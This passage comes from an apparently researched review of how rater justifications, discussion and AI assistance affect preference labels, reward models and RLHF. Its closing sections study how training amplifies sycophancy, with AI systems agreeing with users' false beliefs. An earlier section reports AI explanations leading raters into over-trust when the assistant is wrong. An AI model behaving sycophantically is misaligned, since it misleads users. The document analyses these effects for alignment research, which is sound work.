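Some developers already require reasons from raters. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that NVIDIA released with written justifications for each choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes its larger successor, for which more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions compared 40,476 pairs of answers. Three to five raters compared each pair, and each rater explained their choice in 10 to 50 words. The instructions encouraged them to check facts online but banned the use of language models.

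Neither project had a comparison group that chose without writing justifications, so high agreement in these datasets can't show that justifications help. Much of the agreement comes from filtering. For each pair, the researchers kept only the three labels closest to one another, then dropped the pair if those three were still too far apart. In the 2024 dataset, this raised agreement from a weighted kappa (which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size) of 0.489 to 0.843. Leaving out pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. The 2025 dataset had a weighted kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering.

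Such filtering can make almost any group of raters look reliable. Raters chose from six preference levels, from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. If five people click at random, at least three must prefer the same answer, and their labels can differ by at most 2 points. That is close enough to pass the filter, so the researchers would keep every pair. The three closest labels would have a weighted kappa of about 0.89, as high as the published figure. The real raters weren't clicking at random, since their agreement in the 2024 dataset was well above chance before filtering. But the 0.489 figure is the better guide to how much raters agree when they have to write justifications, and there is no comparable figure for raters who don't.

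The lack of a control group also makes it hard to explain differences within the data. In the 2025 dataset, raters managed by Scale AI often judged one answer clearly better, while those managed by another company, Translated, were more cautious. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be more decisive, or that the multilingual prompts given to Translated were easier. But Scale AI also supplied the raters for the 2024 dataset, and their combined verdicts clustered around a tie, so if training explains the difference, it must have changed between the two projects.

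In the 2024 dataset, 57.6% of justifications stated the verdict only in the first sentence, and 7.3% stated it only in the last. This could mean that most raters decided first and looked for reasons afterwards. They may also have been copying the published examples in the instructions, which all open with the verdict. One of these examples prefers an answer for its style, formatting and additional facts, so a rater could follow the instructions faithfully and still reward length and headings.

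Wang and colleagues also tested whether raters' written justifications help to train an AI judge. They trained one version to write an explanation and then a verdict, rearranging the raters' sentences so that the verdict came last. They trained another only on labels showing which answer had won. On RewardBench, a test that uses pairs of answers where the better one is known, the first version scored 88.1 and the second scored 90.0. The researchers suggest that a model may learn why an answer is better more effectively from labels than from people's explanations. They caution that the dataset was small, with about 6,600 tasks, and that raters wrote in whatever form they liked.

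This result seems to conflict with Blair and colleagues' finding that extra conversation makes predictions more accurate. But their reward model had only four or six examples from each person, so a single sentence about what mattered to that person could determine many of its predictions. NVIDIA's judge could find patterns in thousands of labels from many people, and any one rater's explanation added little. Neither comparison shows whether writing makes raters choose better. In NVIDIA's test, for example, both versions of the judge learned from labels by people who had written justifications.

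### Criteria before the choice

If a reason written after the choice is a weak check, a developer could ask raters to state their criteria before they see the answers. Wu recommends this but doesn't test it. In the rent example, a rater who had to write "the figure must be right" beforehand would find it harder to justify picking B for its headings.

The 2024 NVIDIA dataset comes close to this design. Before choosing between two answers, raters scored each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The instructions ranked following the user's request first, correctness second, and formatting and clarity after those. The difference between the two answers' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the final preference. The scores may have guided the choice, or raters may have liked one answer from the start and scored it higher to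 match. The choice still added information, because raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

The project also removed the option of a tie, to make raters choose a side and look harder for small differences. About 22% of the pairs left after filtering still averaged out to a tie because raters had chosen opposite sides, and the researchers excluded these pairs from training. There was no comparison group that could declare a tie, so it is impossible to know whether the rule made raters look harder or made them guess.

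A trial could separate these possibilities with three groups of raters. The first would only choose, the second would choose and then explain, and the third would score correctness or name the deciding criterion before choosing. All three would judge the same pairs, some with a planted error such as the wrong doubling time, and would judge some of them again a few days later. If the third group caught more errors than the second, that would suggest that stating criteria first matters. If the second and third groups caught more errors than the first by about the same margin, the more likely cause would be the effort of writing, or knowing that somebody might read it.

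## What happens when raters hear other people's reasons, or a model's?

Raters can become much more accurate when they argue with one another about questions that have a right answer. Explanations from an AI model tend to help raters when the model is right and mislead them when it is wrong. Discussion and model explanations can both raise agreement even if raters have only copied, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that the labels improved.

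### Arguing in pairs

*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that lets crowd workers who disagree argue by text chat. Workers first learn the rules of the task, pass a quiz and practise recognising a good argument. They answer every question alone, and then the software pairs people who gave different answers. Either person can end the chat, whether or not they have agreed. A worker may then discuss the same question with someone else who disagrees with them.

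In the first test, workers had to decide whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a certain place. The official rules are tricky. For example, workers may conclude that a national official lives in the country, but not that a city official lives in the city. Discussion raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for a group that only read one argument for the opposite answer. Each discussion took a worker 225 seconds on average, while reading an argument and reconsidering took 14 seconds.

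The second test used word puzzles. In a practice example, workers had to choose from "business", "card" and "knot" the word that was related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card", because a knot is also a unit of speed. Twelve workers each solved seven harder puzzles, and discussion raised their accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%, or 83 answers out of 84.

These puzzles suit discussion unusually well. Chen and colleagues made sure each had one best answer, and a worker who has overlooked a meaning can recognise it as soon as a partner mentions it. The mistake in the rent example is similar, since one rater can show another that the growth compounds. Many other pairs of chatbot answers have no single point that settles which is better. Neither test included a group that reconsidered without hearing an argument, so some of the improvement may have come from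 reconsidering alone.

Workers who had discussed questions also did slightly better on new ones they answered alone, but the difference could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest saving discussion for the hardest tasks, such as building test sets. For ordinary training data, they think it may be cheaper to collect more labels and accept the noise.

### Disagreements that discussion can't settle

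Some questions may have no single right answer. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, therefore let crowd workers label a case "irresolvable" after discussing it. The 316 workers judged either whether a sentence linked a person to a place or whether an Amazon review was sarcastic. The procedure had four stages, starting an hour apart:

1. Workers labelled ten texts alone and highlighted their evidence.
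2. The software put them in groups of three, with one dissenter on each disputed text, and each person explained their choice in a group chat.
3. They continued the discussion, then privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable".
4. They saw one another's final answers and explained why they had or hadn't agreed.

Private voting made it harder to copy the group at the last moment, but the researchers offered a $0.50 bonus whenever everyone in a group chose the expert answer, which gave people a reason to agree.

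Groups were less likely to agree when workers blamed the dispute on personal taste, a vague definition or contradictory evidence. This fits the idea that discussion corrects oversights more easily than it settles differences in standards. But workers named the cause after the discussion, so some may have called a case subjective because they had failed to agree on it.

Pairs, which formed when one member of a group dropped out, reached agreement more often than groups of three, but this doesn't rule out majority pressure. A pair agrees if only one person switches, whereas a group of three agrees only if the dissenter switches alone or both of the others switch and the dissenter doesn't. If everyone switched independently with the same probability, pairs would agree exactly twice as often as groups of three.

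Schaekermann and colleagues also included small comparison groups that reconsidered without discussion, and some of these raters could see how others had voted. Official rules gave known answers for 25 of the 40 sentences about people and places. The researchers conclude that discussion can increase accuracy and that exchanging reasons is important.

Knowing why raters differ helps in choosing a remedy. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) separately measure how unsure individual raters are about an item (ambiguity) and how much raters' views differ from one another (disagreement). They reduce ambiguity by adding context, such as the post that an online comment replies to. To address disagreement, they have raters deliberate and write new guidelines.

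They tested this on ratings of word similarity and comment toxicity. Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for similarity and 25.7% for toxicity. Among the most disputed tenth, guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for similarity and 11.2% for toxicity. Items with extreme scores usually score less extremely when rated again, so the fairest comparison is with equally uncertain items that people rate again without added context or guidelines.

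Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.1% for words and 3.5% for comments. People who understand a comment better may see more clearly that they object to different things. In a simulation, choosing a remedy for each item lowered both kinds of uncertainty among the treated items, but the reduction was not statistically significant once Chen and Zhang included the untreated items.

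The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study could have benefited from both remedies: more context about who would receive each answer, and a guideline on whether answers must remind users that they are talking to an AI.

### Reflecting before a group discussion

Discussion might also work better if people thought about their reasons first. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* with 1,173 people in the United States. Each group of three discussed a policy on work requirements for Medicaid, funding for public broadcasting or live facial recognition by police.

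Participants read a neutral summary and then spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked to a chatbot that asked about their views, the limits of their knowledge and how an opponent might reason. Others worked alone, answering similar questions in writing. The rest watched an unrelated video. A language model then scored the group discussions for qualities such as giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. The table gives the effect sizes (d).

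| Comparison | All groups | Groups with opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against video | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot against writing alone | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Writing alone against video | No detectable effect | 0.08 (could be chance) |

Writing alone also left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did (d = 0.14). The chatbot may have helped because its questions, unlike fixed ones, could follow up on what the person had just said.

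The same model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. If participants picked up the chatbot's way of arguing, the model might have given them higher scores for it. Li and colleagues found good agreement between its scores, those of another Google model and human checks of 108 messages. But human checks of so few messages could easily miss a modest bias towards one of the three groups.

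The chatbot also led people to revise their opinions earlier. Before the group discussion, 30.1% of those who had used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% after writing alone and 17.4% after the video. By the end of the discussion, the total change was about the same in all three conditions. The questions had no correct answers, so Li and colleagues couldn't test whether people had moved in the right direction.

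### Reasons written by a model

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model gives people reasons instead of only asking them questions. They had GPT-4o argue for and against possible answers to everyday questions, such as where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that it is private and quiet, and the argument against was that many people share theirs. Neither argument added facts about the person in the question.

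People rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Some saw the argument in favour, some the argument against, and some both. The figures below are averages across the study's two question sets.

| Arguments shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| In favour | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
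| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

All three treatments, including the balanced pair of arguments, narrowed the gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers. Arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that defending something obvious makes people question whether it is obvious.

The ratings without arguments came from different people in an earlier study, so the gap may have narrowed partly because the new raters avoided the ends of the scale. It is safer to compare only the new ratings, in which wrong answers scored 2.84 with an argument in favour and 1.91 with an argument against.

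*Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023) studied whether a model's explanations make labellers more consistent. Eleven volunteers judged whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. ChatGPT's explanations picked out important words and gave reasons why the post might or might not be an advertisement, but didn't include its verdict. The share of posts on which everyone in a group agreed was 8 percentage points higher with explanations than without.

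Labellers also agreed more with ChatGPT's verdicts when they saw its explanations, even though the verdicts themselves were hidden. Legal experts' agreement was 77.5% without explanations and 92.0% with them, but only two experts worked in each condition, and they were different people. Four other volunteers labelled the posts both without and with explanations, and their agreement with ChatGPT rose from 78.5% to 87.0%.

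The researchers had told ChatGPT to favour "sponsored" when it was unsure. Labellers who saw its explanations marked 59.8% of posts as sponsored, compared with 54.6% for those who didn't. The instruction may have influenced them, but among the four labellers who worked both with and without explanations, the share marked as sponsored was only 1.4 percentage points higher with them. Much of the overall gap could therefore come from differences between the labellers in each group.

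The study has little evidence on accuracy. It tested accuracy on posts with an open disclosure such as "#ad", where the success rate rose from 90.6% to 93.8%, a difference of one post in 32. Bertaglia and colleagues warn that labellers who agree may be making the same mistake. Seven of the eight people who saw explanations said they felt more confident, but that is not evidence that they were right more often.

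### Help with checking facts

With an AI assistant, raters can be more accurate on average but less accurate than they would have been alone on the items where the assistant is wrong. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about research at Google DeepMind, calls this second effect over-trust. The opposite problem is under-trust, in which raters fail to use correct help.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurately human raters and an AI assistant checked sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The researchers compared both sets of verdicts with high-quality human labels. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. On its own, it was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

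The researchers were most interested in the 280 sentences the assistant was least certain about, of which it got only 60.5% right. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and one group had no help.

| Help shown | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
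| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse than without help |
| The same, with a confidence score | 84% | Worse than without help |
| Verdict and confidence score only | Better than without help | Worse than without help |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Two full explanations for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict gained the most accuracy when the assistant was right, but also lost the most when it was wrong. Overall, their accuracy did not improve significantly. The gain and loss would cancel exactly if raters' accuracy on the sentences the assistant got wrong fell from 61.5% to about 39%.

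Only the version with search results and quotations clearly helped overall. Raters can check quotations and draw their own conclusions, so quotations can be useful even when the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The opposing explanations may have failed because raters ignored so much of the text. Unlike the workers in Cicero, these raters couldn't question either side.

Jain and colleagues then used the assistant's own verdict where it was confident and a majority vote of raters elsewhere. This combination was right 89.3% of the time with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. Practice may have helped raise the second figure, because participants from earlier rounds could join that experiment.

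In a later round, unaided raters were right 82.7% of the time across the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the uncertain sentences, and the full explanation, with its verdict and confidence score, made raters less accurate than they were without help. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep adapting the help as raters improve. A developer who tests a tool only on beginners could therefore keep using it after it has started to make raters less accurate.

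### How shared errors weaken a majority vote

Suppose five raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The table compares two changes that produce the same rise in agreement. In the first, all five copy one rater's answer on half the items. In the second, each rater learns to judge more accurately, without copying.

| | One rater is right | Two raters agree | Majority of five is right |
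|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 75% | 62.5% | 90% |
| After copying | 75% | 81% | 82% |
| After learning | 89.5% | 81% | 99% |

When all five copy, their five votes contain only one judgement, and if that judgement is wrong nobody is left to outvote it.

An assistant can have the same effect without changing individual accuracy. In the fact-checking figures for the full explanation without a confidence score, a fall to 39% would cancel the gain, leaving a single rater right 67% of the time with or without help. If raters' errors are otherwise independent and the sentences within each column are equally hard, the accuracy of a majority of five would still fall from 80% to 71%, because mistakes that had been spread across different sentences would now be concentrated on those the assistant got wrong.

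Raters' errors also overlap when nobody influences them, because some items are hard for everyone. In the first fact-checking experiment, majority voting over about five ratings per sentence raised accuracy from 75.1% to only 80.6%. If the errors had been fully independent, accuracy would have risen to about 90%. Copying increases the overlap by spreading mistakes that would otherwise have stayed with one person.

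Discussion needn't make the combined answer less accurate if the groups stay separate. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people at a live event for numerical estimates, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then agreed on an answer in groups of five. The average of as few as four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual first answers.

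People in the same group may have shared errors, but the groups didn't hear one another, so errors could still cancel between them. This result was an average of numerical estimates, so it doesn't directly predict how well a majority vote on chatbot answers would work. Cicero's changing pairs offer less protection against shared errors, because a worker persuaded in one chat can repeat the argument in the next. Some workers did this, which spreads bad arguments as well as good ones.

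Separate groups don't solve the problem when every rater uses the same AI assistant, because its mistakes reach all the groups. A developer could keep the labels raters gave before seeing the assistant's advice, so there are still independent votes to count. Like any reflection step, the advice needs testing against known answers and a comparison group. The useful counts are how many wrong labels became right and how many right labels became wrong, reported separately for items the assistant got wrong.

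## How do changed labels alter the reward model and the trained system?

Random errors in preference labels mostly shrink the differences between a reward model's scores. A bias that raters share can change which answers score highest, and training then makes those answers more common. The effect of a reflection step on an AI system should therefore depend on which kind of error the step removes or adds.

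### What flips and biases do to the scores

Suppose someone flips a random share f of the labels, so that the losing answer becomes the winner. If a share q of raters prefer answer A, the share of labels that favour A becomes

q′ = f + (1 − 2f) × q

and the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(q′/(1 − q′)). When 88% of raters prefer A, the gap is 2.0 with no flips, 1.4 with 10% of labels flipped, 1.0 with 20% and 0.6 with 30%. It reaches zero at 50%. Until then A stays ahead, and so does the preferred answer in every other pair. With enough labels, random flips leave the ranking intact.

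A shared bias can reverse the ranking, as the raters' preference for headings did in the rent example. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect reward models to learn any bias that comes from raters' distress.

A bias changes the ranking of answers only if it depends on something in the answers themselves. If the two answers are shown in random order, for example, a preference for the one on the left becomes noise. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, under certain conditions, training on labels whose errors favour one side is equivalent to training on labels with random flips.

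The same reasoning may explain a result in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which added errors to graded ratings. Reward models trained on systematically shifted ratings scored between 80.8% and 84.6% on RewardBench, compared with 84.3% for clean ratings. Random errors in 25% of the labels lowered the score to 80.4%. A uniform shift along the rating scale isn't tied to length or tone, so it gives the model no new feature to reward.

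Label errors that depend on answer length do more harm than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports a test with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a system on preference labels without a separate reward model. The trained system still implies a score for each answer, and with clean labels the preferred answer scored higher in 63.3% of pairs. Flipping 10% of labels at random reduced this to 62.3%, while flipping 10% based on answer length reduced it to 51.7%, little better than guessing. Length-dependent flips did more damage at every rate up to 40%. The exact size of the difference is uncertain, because flipping 10% of labels based on length did more harm than flipping 20% or 30%.

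### Flipping labels at random

Wu, who ran the experiment on swapped answers, also tested how wrong labels affect reward models. The data came from the same public Anthropic dataset, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. Wu flipped between 0% and 50% of the training labels, then trained reward models based on two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Wu repeated each condition with three to five random starting points.

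The main measure was the reward margin, which is how much higher the reward model scored the chosen answer than the rejected one, averaged over the test pairs. Wu estimates that flipping 16.3% of labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and flipping 32.6% halved it for the larger. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors. But if a reward model fitted the labels exactly, flipping 25% of them would at least halve every gap between scores, so the larger model's result needs further explanation. After a single pass through the data, even the version trained on clean labels may not have fitted them exactly. Wu also tested no rates between 30% and 50%, so the 32.6% comes from a curve drawn through the points on either side.

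The more detailed figures below are for the smaller model.

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy on test pairs | Test pairs where the higher-scoring answer changed | Correlation of length with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 points | – | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% | 0.15 |

Accuracy hardly fell at first because it only measures which answer scores higher, and random flips mainly affect the margin. Wu treats this as a warning that accuracy, the standard check, conceals damage. But a smaller margin isn't necessarily damage, because reward scores have no fixed scale. If all the scores were halved, a developer could compensate by training harder against the reward.

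The third column shows changes in ranking, which can't be undone that way. With 10% of labels flipped, the model reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Part of the 11% may be ordinary variation between training runs, since two models trained on identical clean labels would also disagree about some close pairs.

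The last column suggests that random errors can indirectly strengthen a bias. As the labels became less informative, longer answers tended to score higher. The correlation in the table drops when 50% of the labels are flipped, where all the scores are close together, but the correlation between the rankings by length and by score was highest there, at 0.39. Those labels contain almost no information about length, so the preference for longer answers must have come from somewhere else, such as the language model on which Wu built the reward model.

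Even the clean labels contained errors. The dataset's creators agreed with their raters only about 63% of the time, and Wu infers from this that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong. If the creators and raters erred independently and equally often, each would have been wrong about 25% of the time. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding flips to labels that may already have been quite noisy.

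### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Wu tested whether damaged reward models lead to worse answers by using best-of-N selection. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. This imitates how training favors high-scoring answers, but doesn't change the language model. Wu used 200 prompts and up to 64 answers for each.

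Wu judged the selected answers with a "gold" scorer, the reward model trained on the unflipped labels. When the clean reward model selected the answers, the gold score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of flipped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Every reward model's own scores rose as it chose from more answers, including those of the model trained on 50% flips. That rise is guaranteed, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 16, even if the scores are random. Wu is still right that a developer can't use a reward model's own rising scores as evidence of better answers.

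The gold scorer learned from the original labels, including any preference their raters had for long or flattering answers. A falling gold score therefore shows that the selected answers match those labels less well, but not that a person with access to the facts would find them worse. The scorer also favours the clean reward model, which learned from the same labels. Judging the selected answers against known correct answers would avoid both problems.

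### Do errors on close pairs do the most harm?

In another experiment, Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of training pairs with the highest reward margins (the "easy" pairs) or the 30% with the lowest (the "hard" pairs). Flipping hard pairs nearly eliminated the reward margin in both kinds of model, while flipping easy pairs left it largely intact. In the smaller model, the higher-scoring answer changed on 40% of test pairs after hard flips and 23% after easy flips. Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs, where raters are most likely to make them, are far more damaging than errors on clear ones.

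The Bradley-Terry model predicts the opposite, because under it a wrong label distorts the scores most on an easy pair. If the pairs with the lowest margins are near-ties, raters' labels on them split almost evenly between the two answers. Flipping all those labels leaves the split almost even, so the reward model loses very little.

Wu doesn't say which model's margins determined the ranking, or whether the margins were signed. A signed margin is negative when the model scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. The clean model was right on only about two-thirds of test pairs, so if the margins were signed, the lowest 30% would be mostly pairs where the model disagreed with the label. Flipping those labels would make them match the model's scores, so signed margins don't explain the result either.

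Sorting the pairs in the wrong order would produce this pattern, but nothing in the paper shows that this happened. The pattern may also reflect a real effect that the simple model misses. Wu offers the code on request, so others could check the ranking and repeat the experiment. Until someone does, the result is too weak to justify spending a reflection budget on the closest pairs.

### Training on high-agreement and low-agreement pairs

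An older experiment gives another reason for doubt. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used pairs of summaries from OpenAI's summarisation data that more than one rater had judged. On one pair, 22 raters split 11 to 11, and on another all 22 chose the same summary. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the most agreement, the pairs with the least, a selection that matched the range of agreement in the original data, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other pairs.

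The reward model trained on low-agreement pairs was clearly the least accurate, and the one trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate. If labels on close pairs add so little to a reward model's accuracy, flipping them probably would not seriously harm it.

Gooding and Mansoor also compared the models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model. A correlation of 1 would mean the scores and ratings gave the same order, and 0 would mean they had no relationship.

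| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Most agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The reward model trained on high-agreement data tracked factual consistency best, perhaps because raters easily agree that a summary contradicts its source. The model trained on a spread of agreement levels was better at recognising well-organised summaries that included the important content. Gooding and Mansoor conclude that data with different levels of agreement teaches a reward model different aspects of quality, and that aiming for maximum agreement can limit the model to superficial ones.

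Chance may explain most of the differences between the models. The researchers acknowledge that the random sample and the spread contained similar mixes of agreement levels, yet the models trained on them had correlations with factual consistency of 0.69 and 0.35. If two similar sets of 2,000 pairs can produce a difference that large, the contrast between the high-agreement model and the others is weak evidence. The poor result for the low-agreement model is more convincing, because that model did worst on all four measures.

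The researchers then used each reward model to train a small summariser and measured how much its wording overlapped with reference summaries. The spread gave the highest overlap and the low-agreement pairs the lowest. Overlap is a crude measure by current standards, since a good summary can use different words.

The experiment varied which pairs the model learned from, but not how carefully raters judged them. If a reflection step raises agreement on the same pairs, its effects may be quite different from those of discarding the pairs on which people disagree.

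### What happens to the trained system when developers discard disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how five ways of handling rater disagreement affect the trained system. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 answers, and they gave different ratings 85% of the time. The researchers then used DPO to train seven language models on the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the models' new answers.

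| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, kept separate | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater's rating only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that disagreement contains useful information. The amount of data could also explain some of the gap. The full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings, while keeping one rating per answer leaves at most 1,761. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of answers, or roughly 260, so the weak result for unanimous ratings may come largely from a shortage of examples.

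Like a majority vote, averaging leaves one rating per answer, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating. An average can preserve a weaker form of one rater's strong objection, which a majority vote deletes. If two raters give an answer 1 for toxicity and the third gives it 5, the majority rating is 1 and the average, after rounding, is 2. The more detailed scale also helped. Using the full scale lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.198 when ratings were reduced to "toxic" or "not toxic", although the two-way version also left out neutral ratings.

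Another experiment trained models on ratings from different groups. Men rated the same answers as less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings scored 0.035 higher for toxicity than models trained on women's. The difference between men's and women's ratings affected the trained models even though agreement within each sex was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38).

These results don't show that one group judged toxicity more accurately, or that the least toxic system is the best. GPT-4o-mini's ratings reflect its own standard of toxicity and matched expert judgements 85% of the time. A developer who filters raters or their ratings is still choosing whose views the system learns from. The filter in Ghafouri and colleagues' study, for example, reversed 18.6% of majority harm labels.

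### How a small bias grows in training

Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views raises an answer's chance of being preferred by no more than about 6 percentage points. Reinforcement learning can turn such a weak preference into a much larger change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when this happens.

They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief. Some of the system's possible answers agree with the belief and others correct it. Training rewards high-scoring answers but penalises the system for moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, it multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(k × reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here k is the strength of the pressure: the weaker the penalty for moving away, the larger the k. The effect on agreement is then

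odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (m₁ / m₀)

where m₁ is the average of e^(k × reward) over the system's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its corrections. Agreement becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose raters prefer answers that agree with the false belief 52% of the time, and the answers are otherwise equally good. The reward model then scores agreeing answers higher by ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. If the system originally agreed in 20% of its answers, training has the following effect.

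| Pressure (k) | Odds multiplied by | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 21% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 30 | 11.0 | 73% |

The raters' bias is the same in every row. Training amplifies it because the system can repeatedly produce the slightly favoured kind of answer, and the penalty for doing so shrinks as k rises. If the original system never agreed with the false belief, training would have nothing to amplify and the share would stay at zero.

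Real answers of the same kind vary in quality, which complicates the prediction. Weak training pressure increases agreement if agreeing answers have the higher average reward, but under strong pressure a few exceptional answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% score 5. Weak pressure then increases agreement, because agreeing answers average 1 and corrections average 0.5. Strong pressure reduces it, because the system learns to produce the corrections that score 5.

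Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference in average reward back to the labels. For each comparison between an agreeing answer and a correction, let P be the share of raters who prefer agreement. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, the difference equals the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over these comparisons. (If the model fits poorly, a bias in the labels must be large enough to outweigh the error to carry over to the rewards.) Near-unanimous rejection of a few blatant falsehoods can therefore outweigh a mild preference for agreement elsewhere. If 60% of raters prefer agreement in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, agreement wins 54% of the votes overall, but the average is −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction.

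The researchers tested the theory on questions from Sharma and colleagues' work, such as whether muscle turns into fat without exercise. The user suggested a wrong answer in some prompts and challenged a correct one in others. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and three public reward models trained on human comparisons scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

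Shapira and colleagues next used best-of-N selection with answers from a different language model. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured it and less common on the others. This supports the theory, but the test was easy to pass because the same reward model measured the preference and selected the answers. A system that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before it, but this is weaker evidence because it comes from only one pair of systems.

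Some of the measured preference may be for style. The researchers produced the two kinds of answer with different instructions and didn't control for length or warmth, so an encouraging tone could have earned part of the reward they attribute to agreement. They also didn't collect human labels for these prompts, so the experiment doesn't show that raters' bias produced the preference, although the mathematics shows how it could.

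They conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts, because a user who holds a false belief is likely to prefer the answer that matches it. If so, a user's thumbs-up is a riskier training signal than an independent rater's label.

### What a reflection step would change

None of these experiments trained one system on raters' first judgements and another on their considered judgements, so the effects of a reflection step on training are inferred from the formulas and from experiments with other kinds of changed labels.

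In the rent example, answer A is really 1 point better, but a shared bias adds 2 points to answer B. The table applies the formula for training pressure, with k = 2, to a system that originally produced answers like A and answers like B equally often.

| Effect of the reflection step | β | Bias towards B | B's lead in reward | Answers like B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 points | 1.0 | 88% |
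| Removes noise | 2 | 2 points | 2.0 | 98% |
| Removes most of the bias | 1 | 0.5 points | −0.5 | 27% |
| Removes most of the bias but adds 1 point of a new one | 1 | 1.5 points | 0.5 | 73% |

When raters share a bias, removing noise makes the result worse, because more consistent labels lead the reward model to score the answers that bias favors even further above the alternatives. A developer could offset this by reducing the training pressure, but that would also weaken the reward for real quality on other prompts. Removing noise does help when raters have little shared bias, because the reward model then needs fewer labels to rank answers correctly and is less likely to rely on length.

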